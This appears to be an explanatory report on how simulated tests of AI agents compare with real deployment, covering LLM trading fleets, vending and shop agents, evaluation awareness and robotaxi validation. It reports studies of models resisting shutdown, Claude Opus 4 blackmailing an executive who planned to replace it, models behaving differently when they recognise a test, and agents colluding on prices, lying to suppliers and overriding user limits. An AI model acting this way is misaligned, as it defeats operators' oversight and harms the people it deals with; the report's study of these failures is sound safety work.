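Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group (DXRG), which ran two fleets of LLM trading agents in 2026. The first fleet traded with real money for 21 days in February and March, exchanging the cryptocurrency ether for 12 memecoins, which are tokens based mostly on jokes and internet trends. Each of the 3,505 users' accounts had its own agent. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

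On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a single minute. The accounts' portfolios also became more similar. Of the tokens held by either account in an average pair, both held 30% at the beginning and 47% at the end. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents had sold at almost the same time, and a large group of these agents bought that way with their owners' money. Such coincidences are more likely when there are only 12 tokens to choose from than on a stock exchange.

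The first fleet also produced 3,878 selling cascades, which Barton and colleagues define as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. Ordinary trading can meet this definition, because the accounts took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain over 21 days, or almost 100 every ten minutes. The 21 days contain only 3,024 separate ten-minute periods, so some cascades must have overlapped or involved different tokens. Most trades (93%) took place in five-minute periods that contained both purchases and sales. One cascade was clearly larger, with 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN at a median interval of 9.5 seconds.

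The typical account lost about half its value, but that figure doesn't measure the losses from herding, because every trade carried a 2.3% fee. An account that invested all its money and then sold everything, 15 times over, would lose half its value to fees even if prices never moved.

The list of assets shown to the agents may explain the crowding. Agents in DXRG's second fleet saw nine assets: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most heavily traded. These accounted for 46.5% of purchases and other new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had picked at random. The agents chose the third-largest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-largest, which wasn't. The two were otherwise very similar, so Barton and colleagues attribute the difference to the list. A tester who simulates the agents with a different display may therefore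 miss the asset they would all crowd into.

### Most liquidations came from one configuration

The second fleet traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, from June to mid-August 2026. Users created more than 500 agents, of which about 100 were active at a time. Most accounts held a simulated $10,000 and traded at live prices, while a few used real money. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. A trader deposits collateral and can hold a contract worth several times as much. If losses use up too much of the collateral, the exchange closes the position. This is also a liquidation, but the exchange triggers it regardless of the operator's own loss limit.

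Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these caused 74% of the total losses. Agents using a momentum strategy at the highest trading frequency accounted for 128 of the 205. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions.

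The 128 liquidations involved positions from a group of 70 agents, so one broken agent can't explain the pattern. Barton and colleagues conclude that the danger came from settings chosen at the start rather than from a series of bad decisions. That may be too strong, because users weren't assigned their settings at random, and someone who picks the highest frequency may also write a more aggressive strategy. Whatever the cause, a simulated failure rate of 3.2%, averaged over all users, would be badly wrong for almost everyone, so the operator should test each combination of settings that users can choose.

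The agents also ignored volatility when choosing how much to borrow. Barton and colleagues divided the positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had moved over the previous day, and median leverage was exactly five in every group. At fivefold leverage, a 20% move against the position uses up all the collateral. Prices typically moved about 1.5% in 24 hours in the calmest group and about 8.6% in the most volatile, so the same leverage left far less room for error. The share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. An agent tested only in calm markets might seem to choose sensible leverage when it actually uses the same leverage in all conditions.

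### Instructions compared with enforced limits

DXRG tried to make its agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so for only 45% of new positions. Those positions were no smaller than the others, and 5.8% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to mention the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

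When users wrote a specific leverage in their strategy, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the requested and actual values. Each step up in the risk tolerance setting, which ran from 1 to 5, added about 0.4 to leverage. However, calculating a risk didn't lead the agents to choose a better leverage.

Both fleets had the same five settings and a box for a written strategy, and the two could conflict. In the real-money fleet, the system treated the settings as constraints, so the written strategy had only a small effect. Agents with the lowest activity setting whose written strategy required trading traded in 3.95% of their decisions instead of 1.51%. A user who sets trading frequency to 1 will reasonably take it for a limit, but in the mostly simulated fleet the written strategy routinely overrode this setting, and agents traded far more often than their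 users had chosen. The fleets used different models and markets, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Agents also sometimes kept following instructions that users had deleted. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the old text three weeks later. A test that starts every session with an empty memory can't find this fault. The tester has to run the agent under one set of limits, change the limits without clearing its memory, and check which set it follows.

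An order attached to each position worked better than any instruction. It closed the position after the price moved 2% against the agent or 4% in its favor. In a paired comparison, this improved the average result by 0.39% of the position's value, with a 95% interval from 0.21% to 0.57%. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. The order didn't make the fleet profitable, and the measured gain is probably somewhat overstated because the simulator had no slippage.

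These protective orders also failed in a way that a test of the trading rule alone would have missed. In one 48-hour period, the agents opened 35 positions, 24 of them without a protective order, because the system had reached its quota for such orders and didn't retry after the error. DXRG now wants to combine opening a position and protecting it in one order, so that a position can't open unprotected. Until then, a tester would need to make the protective order fail on purpose and check whether the position closes.

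### How the simulator distorted risk limits

DXRG's simulator filled every order at the current reference price with no slippage, charged no funding costs and liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would. Each error affects a risk limit differently.

Suppose an agent deposits $2,000 and uses fivefold leverage to hold a contract on $10,000 of a coin. The operator's limit closes the position after a loss of $300, which is 3% of the contract and 15% of the deposit. If the real sale has slippage of 0.5%, it costs another $50, and the agent loses 17.5% of its deposit, while the simulator would show a loss of 15%. Leverage increases slippage as a share of the deposit, so even a small error in the simulated fill price can make the simulated account balance much too high or too low.

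Funding is a regular payment between traders who bet on a rise and traders who bet on a fall, and it keeps the contract's price close to the asset's. Suppose the agent has bet on a rise and pays 0.03% of the contract's value a day, which comes to $90 over 30 days. If the price falls by 2.5% in that time, the real loss is $340, above the $300 limit, but the simulator shows a loss of $250 and keeps the position open. Traders can also receive funding, and the simulator then overstates their losses. The error probably had little effect on this fleet, whose agents typically held a position for only about two hours in mid-August. It would matter much more for an agent that holds positions for weeks.

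The late liquidations are the most serious error. Let $L$ be the leverage and $m$ the maintenance margin, the smallest amount of collateral that the exchange accepts as a fraction of the contract's current value. For each dollar of the original contract, the trader has $1/L$ of collateral. If the price falls by a fraction $d$, the remaining collateral is $1/L - d$ and the contract is worth $1 - d$. Liquidation starts when

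$$\frac{1}{L} - d = m(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{1/L - m}{1-m}$$

DXRG's simulator set $m$ to 0.4%, so it didn't liquidate a position with fivefold leverage until the price had fallen by 19.7%. If the real exchange liquidates after a fall half as large, about 10%, then a coin that falls by 12% and recovers would cause a temporary loss in the simulator but a liquidation on the exchange.

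The same error can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose the operator adds a stop-loss at 15% below the purchase price. In the simulator, it always triggers well before liquidation. The real exchange liquidates the position at 10% below the purchase price, before the stop-loss can trigger. Because the simulator liquidates positions late, the fleet's 205 liquidations are probably fewer than the same positions would have had on the real exchange.

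Even with free fills, the fleet did badly. Over four days in August, 41% of its positions made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on Hyperliquid, who paid the real costs. (The humans came from a leaderboard, so they may have been better than average.)

### Missing buyers and disabled stops

Operators have detailed logs of their agents, but they also decide which results to publish. DXRG reports heavy losses and lists three findings it later retracted, which makes its account more believable. Outsiders can't check all of it because the raw records of the second fleet contain user data and remain private. The other two live records also come from the companies that built the systems.

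*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kalshi experiment from the first section, which ran from January to March 2026. The six LLMs lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their real money. Four newer models then traded with simulated money for three days. Their orders always filled, whereas the exchange often rejected the live models' orders because nobody was willing to trade at that price. Three days is too short to compare returns, but the difference in how orders filled matters for any limit that requires the agent to sell. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a position that the agent can't sell may become worthless.

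The enforced cap of 15% per market kept a single bet from ruining an account but did little to limit combined losses from related bets. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. On 11 February, an account run by a test version of Grok 4.20 lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets lost together. Six related bets at the 15% cap would put 90% of an account at risk without breaking the rule. A simulation that treats the outcomes as independent would make this cap look much safer than it is.

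Real-money results from one exchange don't necessarily carry over to another either. From 9 February to 9 March, the same six models also had real accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they lost only 1.1% on average. They could search all of Polymarket for bets, while on Kalshi they chose from a fixed list. One model never traded on Polymarket.

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Hygentra, a company that offers trading agents, reports on four of its own. It has published the trade records, so others can recompute most of its results. The report says that 97.5% of losses stayed within the declared limits, but this figure combines simulated and real trades. Only 483 of the 2,627 trades, or 18%, were real orders, all from 21 July to 27 August 2026. If real orders made up 18% of the losses but included every loss that exceeded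 its limit, only about 87% of the losses on real orders would have stayed within the limits. The true figure is probably higher, but the combined result can't rule out one this low.

Hygentra also disabled automatic stop-losses and profit targets from 13 to 25 August while it moved its systems. Those 13 days, out of 38 with real orders, included a sharp rise in prices. Other processes closed 30 positions during that time. The run that broke the position limit did so earlier, in simulation, where it stayed above the limit for 28 days and reached seven positions. The limit wasn't enforced, and a single attempt to open a sixth position in a test should have revealed that.

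## Stop commands, simulated tools and agents that recognise a test

In Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini sold far less often when it recognized an old hoax. An LLM agent that answers email, orders stock or manages files has many more chances to notice that a situation is fake, because testers have to invent its colleagues and customers. The test results therefore depend partly on how convincing the simulated workplace is.

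### Scripted tools and invented replies

Suppose the agent is allowed to issue refunds. In a scripted workplace, a programmer writes the refund tool, which checks the order number, subtracts the money from a simulated account and returns a confirmation. If the agent refunds the same order twice, the account shows both payments. The tool keeps consistent records, so testers can check what the agent did without relying on its claims. However, a programmer has to write every tool and anticipate every kind of request.

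A second LLM can replace this code. It reads a description of the tool, the agent's request and the history so far, then writes a plausible reply. This lets testers try out tools that nobody has built yet, but the replies aren't guaranteed to be consistent, so the second model may confirm a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system that used an LLM to simulate 36 tools across 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could also have happened in reality. The rest depended on an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool or weren't actual failures.

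Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases. If 68.8% of that agent's failures were also realistic, about 16% of its runs would contain a realistic failure. But the reviewers' figure covers only failures that the simulation produced, so it doesn't measure how many the simulation missed. For example, simulated colleagues who always answer promptly could hide an agent's tendency to guess when nobody replies. The models involved are long out of date, but it is still useful for an operator to check a sample of simulated failures by trying to reproduce them in a copy of the real system.

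### Asking an agent to stop

Telling an LLM agent to stop works only if the agent complies, unlike revoking its passwords. Palisade Research, an organization that studies AI risks, has tested how often LLMs comply when told to stop.

In the best-known test of shutdown resistance, which Schlatter and colleagues published in 2025, LLMs worked through a series of simple problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a message partway through told the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. Schlatter and colleagues reported resistance in up to 97% of runs for some combinations of model and prompt. But the results varied widely between models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of them could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also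 distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist in some situations, which the test supports, from the claim that future systems will resist even when this would cause a catastrophe, which needs further evidence.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test with a robot dog, in simulation and in a real room. An LLM steered the robot on patrol, and pressing a red button would shut the robot down at its next action. After seeing a person press the button, the LLM resisted in 52 of 100 simulated trials and in 3 of 10 physical ones. The physical trials show that the behavior can occur outside a simulation, but ten trials are too few to show that it is less common there, because the results are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

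The wording of the instructions greatly affects how often models resist shutdown. When Palisade Research explicitly told the LLM to allow the shutdown, it resisted less often but still did so in some simulated trials. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind went further, using one of Palisade's simulated environments to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance stopped. From the model's reasoning, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini had resisted in order to finish what it took to be its main goal, not to preserve itself.

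A trading agent could face the same conflict if its prompt includes instructions both to sell 1,000 shares by the close and to allow itself to be shut down. If a stop command arrives at 3 p.m. with 400 shares unsold, the prompt doesn't specify which instruction comes first. Adding one sentence to set the priority is easy, and every operator should probably do it. Operators should still have a stop that cuts the agent's access, because somebody may later edit the prompt, and Google DeepMind tested only one model in one environment. Testers should at least use the exact prompt the agent will run with and try the stop command at several points in its work, including just before it finishes.

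Whether an agent should obey a stop command also depends on who sends it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a live trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists used a purchasing agent called Vendo. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal is less worrying given that the journalists were also trying to trick the agent, in one case with a fake letter on hotel letterhead. An agent that shuts down whenever a customer asks is easy to sabotage. A useful test would send the same stop command from the operator's account and from a customer's, and check that the agent responds differently.

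Cutting access creates problems that a stop request may avoid. If an operator revokes a shop agent's passwords after it has ordered goods, the supplier still delivers them and expects payment. An agent that complies with a request can first list its unfinished business. The operator can therefore ask for a stop, wait a few seconds and cut access regardless of the answer. (The engineering of such a cut is the same as for the trading kill switch.)

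### Three ways to measure test recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 LLMs a set of 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

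They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools.

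These figures depend on details that have little to do with the models' ability. Conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every model, so including many of them changes the scores. The choice of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the difference between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, provided it answers honestly.

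Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring this reasoning that counts comments about a sandbox or an artificial scenario, and even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Li and colleagues cite two such measurements. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested in fewer than 1% of runs.

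Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a simple classifier on them to distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models, and at the best layer the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model might not use it.

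When tests are rare, even a model that recognises them well will mistake many real sessions for tests. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 80% of the tests and 10% of the real sessions. Out of a million sessions, it flags 800 tests and 99,900 real ones, so more than 99% of the flagged sessions involve real customers. If the model behaves worse in sessions it flags as tests, it will also behave worse with those customers.

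### Blackmail in tests and in apparent reality

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), LLMs controlled an email account at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models used the affair to blackmail him. In one version, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

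Claude itself sorted the runs into the two groups, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Whatever led it to call a run a test, such as more careful reasoning, may also have made blackmail less likely in that run. To find out whether recognition changes behavior, researchers have to change the recognition and keep the scenario the same.

Several groups have tested whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes their mixed results. Schoen and colleagues added or removed passages about being tested in models' reasoning, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' activations and also found changes in safety-relevant behavior, but the size and even the direction of the changes varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added and removed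 similar passages in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. One possible explanation is that editing a passage doesn't change the model's underlying judgment. Another is that recognition matters only for some models and tasks.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. An operator therefore can't judge how far to trust a test from the recognition score alone. A model that recognizes tests with an AUROC of 0.89 may behave the same in tests as elsewhere, while one with a lower score may change its behavior whenever it does notice a test.

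According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model described in a 2026 Anthropic report, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose an operator considers two kinds of agent equally likely. A reliable agent behaves well in 99% of runs, whatever it believes. An unreliable one misbehaves at the rates from Anthropic's experiment, 6.5% when it thinks it is in a test and 55.1% when it thinks the situation is real. After one good run in a recognized test, the probability that the agent is reliable is

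$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.935} = 51\%$$

so the test has told the operator almost nothing. After ten good runs, the probability is 64%. If the agent had believed that the situation was real, one good run would have raised the probability to 69% and ten would have raised it above 99.9%. (This assumes independent runs, which is optimistic if all ten use the same story.)

One defense of the test is that good behavior may be a habit that doesn't depend on being watched. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found fit this view. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which learning about evaluations in training may have made models safer, even when they didn't mention being tested. But if the improvement depends on the task resembling an evaluation, it may not carry over to ordinary work.

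Bad results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The model may have misbehaved only because it suspected the scenario wasn't real. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about his company's tests, Petersson (2026) calls this fair enough, since skipping the payment would hurt nobody. Similarly, a model that finds an affair, a plan to replace it and an opportunity for blackmail in the same inbox might reasonably suspect that the scenario is fictional and play along.

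That explanation doesn't fit the runs in which Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real and blackmailed the executive anyway. A model's statement may not match what it internally represents, but an operator can't dismiss the 55.1% blackmail rate just because the plot was unlikely.

The stop-command tests raise a milder form of the same issue. Even if the agents resisted only because their instructions conflicted, the result is still a valid warning for an operator whose own prompt contains that conflict.

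### Scenarios rebuilt from real use

Testers can try to make a test harder to recognise by starting from real records instead of an invented story. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having another model write a new one. Everything before that reply is authentic, including the user's typing errors and changes of subject.

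Li and colleagues tested whether this removes the traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. They let models rewrite up to the last nine messages. However many messages the models rewrote, conversations that had begun with Claude still looked more like real use than those that had begun with GPT or Gemini. The original author accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in scores, and this share didn't steadily decline as the models rewrote more messages. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family, which a company can't do before that family has any users.

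Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition of a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew the correct result because they had trained the difference into the model, but a tester who adjusts an ordinary model doesn't know what the correct result is. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model from its developer can't use it.

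Petersson's company, Andon Labs, copies a real business at a chosen moment. The copied agent keeps its memory and history from weeks of real operation, but from then on it receives simulated replies instead of real ones. Petersson reports far fewer signs that agents recognise the test, especially in the first few turns. When he asked a copy of a store agent whether it was in a simulation, it said it was running a real store. That answer is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out recognition.

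Copying also lets testers repeat rare events. Gemini, running a radio station, had played a song associated with the Nazi-era German army at a listener's request. Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero in 25 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence, and the result applies only to this request at this station. In some runs, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but the agent still played it.

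A copy of this kind is probably the most convincing test available for a software agent, but it becomes less realistic as it runs, because every message after the first simulated reply depends on what the simulator invented. Such a copy is better suited to testing one decision than to predicting how a business will do over the next year.

### A simulated vending machine and a real one

Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, in which an LLM runs a simulated vending machine business. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and is scored on the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best models earn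 a small fraction of that.

The final balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. Petersson reports that agents formed price cartels and lied to suppliers about competing offers, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to send it. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to two rivals in a recent competition and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished that competition with the highest average balance, $11,182.

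Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines at AI companies by that summer, with more than $14,000 in sales.

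For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Losing weeks became rare. But an employee nearly got it to sign a contract that fixed a future price for onions, which a 1958 US law prohibits, and another persuaded it without evidence that a colleague had won an election for chief executive.

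Anthropic had also added a second agent as a manager to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots.

The table compares the simulated business with several real ones.

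| Business | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench competition, one simulated year | Claude Opus 5 | Average final balance of $11,182 |
| Office shop, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few weeks with a loss |
| Café in Stockholm, spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost about $6,000 before fixed costs |
| Store in San Francisco, April to September 2026 | Several Claude models | About $60,000 left of $100,000 |

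These results can't show how well Vending-Bench predicts real profits, because the businesses and models differ. They also seem to contradict each other. In the simulation, a skilled human would earn several times as much as the best model, but Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running the real office machine. His impression as a founder may be wrong, or the simulation may reward strategies that can't be used with an office vending machine.

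The San Francisco store is a harder test. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first in the Vending-Bench 2 results that Petersson presented, was one of three Claude models that took turns running the store. By 22 June, the store had made 512 sales worth $17,194 and used $15,744 of LLM computing. By September, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), revenue had reached only about $20,000, roughly what the LLM had cost. Most of the revenue had therefore come in the first three months, possibly because of publicity around the opening.

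People also intervened more than one would expect with an "autonomous" agent. etailment reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because the agent, Luna, didn't reliably follow labor law. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. In a simulated year with nobody prompting the agent, the employee might have kept arriving late without being dismissed.

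Real customers and heavy workloads exposed other weaknesses. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the Stockholm café's agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. Vendo lost track of several of the journalists' orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then ordered everything the night before the event. Testers could now add both situations to a simulation, but only because they have already happened.

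Operating a real business doesn't guarantee useful data either. After GPT-5.5 took over the café, Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. The model concluded from the sales records that the current hours were best because there had never been any sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

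## Automated vehicles: simulated tests against road records

Robotaxis have a much longer operating record than LLM agents that trade or run shops. Robotaxi developers still rely heavily on simulation, because serious crashes are too rare for test drives alone to show that a car is safe before it carries passengers.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In the US in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, the number of miles without a death needed to rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence is

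$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. The relative error of a count of $x$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so the estimate requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

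The calculation gives the developer no credit for anything done before the first mile. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose group revisited the problem, considers this unrealistic and asks instead how much the driving adds to the confidence the developer already had. But he concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify before the driving began.

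Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, based on the sum of its figures for five areas. It drove roughly 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. Even at that pace, driving 275 million miles would take well over a year, and a developer can't wait that long to approve each software update.

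### Three ways to simulate traffic

Many simulated tests start from a recorded drive. If a human test driver took control to avoid a crash, developers can rerun the situation to find out what the software would have done. In 2.1 million miles of supervised driving between 2010 and 2016, Waymo's cars had 14 crashes, and the other driver was at fault in all of them. According to *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes, all caused by the software, if the human hadn't been able to take over. The road record doesn't include these seven crashes, and nobody can check the predictions, because the human did take over.

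Testers can also reconstruct a real crash from video, skid marks and vehicle data, then replace one of the drivers with the software. The other vehicle usually follows its reconstructed path. If the software reaches an intersection two seconds earlier than the human did, it may avoid the crash by luck, so the tester has to start it on a collision course. Reconstruction can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause. Suppose the software avoids 90 of 100 human crashes but has 30 crashes on trips that humans completed safely. Crashes fall from 100 to 40, a 60% reduction, but a tester using only the reconstructions would calculate 90%.

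*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes a third method, a highway simulation in which other vehicles behave dangerously more often than normal. The tested car crashed in 4.6% of runs, and importance sampling converted this into an estimated crash rate for normal traffic. For all five crash types, the estimates agreed with direct simulation of normal traffic to within the precision of the test. This confirms that the importance sampling works, but not that the simulated normal traffic resembles traffic on a real highway.

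*TeraSim* (2025) also generates traffic that reacts to the tested car. About 6,000 runs with the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, gave an estimate of one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Checking that estimate would require road data from the same software. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the test couldn't reveal failures to detect them.

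| Method | How other road users behave | Closest market test |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a recorded drive | They repeat their recorded movements | Order book replay |
| Reconstructing a crash | They usually follow the reconstructed path | Replay of a recorded market crash |
| Generating encounters | They react as programmed | Agent-based market simulator |

Missing reactions from other participants matter less in a short driving test than in a market replay. A driver one second from a collision can only brake or steer, and the car's tires limit both, whereas a buyer in a market can cancel a bid in milliseconds because of a rumor.

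### Matching the simulator to a test track

To check a simulator, engineers run the same maneuver on a track and on the computer. For an emergency stop, they can compare stopping distances:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. A car traveling at 25 mph with a delay of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 22.5 feet per second squared stops in about 39 feet. If the engineers set a tolerance of 5% beforehand, the simulated distance has to be within about 2 feet of that. They also have to repeat the track run, because a tolerance smaller than the natural variation between runs would be meaningless.

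A simulator can match the real car's stopping distance at one speed and miss it at another. Suppose the simulator uses a delay of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 20 feet per second squared. At 25 mph, the two errors cancel, and the simulated car stops in 39 feet, as the real one does. At 50 mph, the real car stops in 138 feet and the simulated one in 145, which is outside the tolerance. The engineers should therefore compare the delay and the braking separately, and state the conditions in which the simulator is valid, such as dry roads and speeds up to 30 mph. Results for a wet road would need new track runs.

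If a simulated car passes a test by stopping one foot short of a pedestrian, but the simulator can be wrong by two feet, the real car might hit the pedestrian. Even perfect braking physics doesn't show that the simulated cameras and lidar (laser sensors) produce realistic data, so their output needs a separate comparison with real sensor data.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The UN Regulation covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

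GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed Global Technical Regulation, which requires "multi-pillar" validation that combines simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Each makes up for a weakness of the others. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, track tests can check the simulator's physics without endangering the public, and road tests expose the car to situations that nobody planned. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence shows the system to be safe enough, and monitor its vehicles after launch.

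Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written before the vote, explains that each participating country implements the Global Technical Regulation through its own rulemaking. The vote therefore didn't automatically change any country's law. The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

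### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) provides the most detailed peer-reviewed evidence. It compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers for 11 types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, its rates were 96% lower for intersection crashes with injuries, 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% lower for those that injured cyclists. No type was significantly more common than with human drivers, though there is little data on the rarer types.

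Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with drivers of recent cars that had modern driver assistance, so old cars in the human comparison group don't explain the result.

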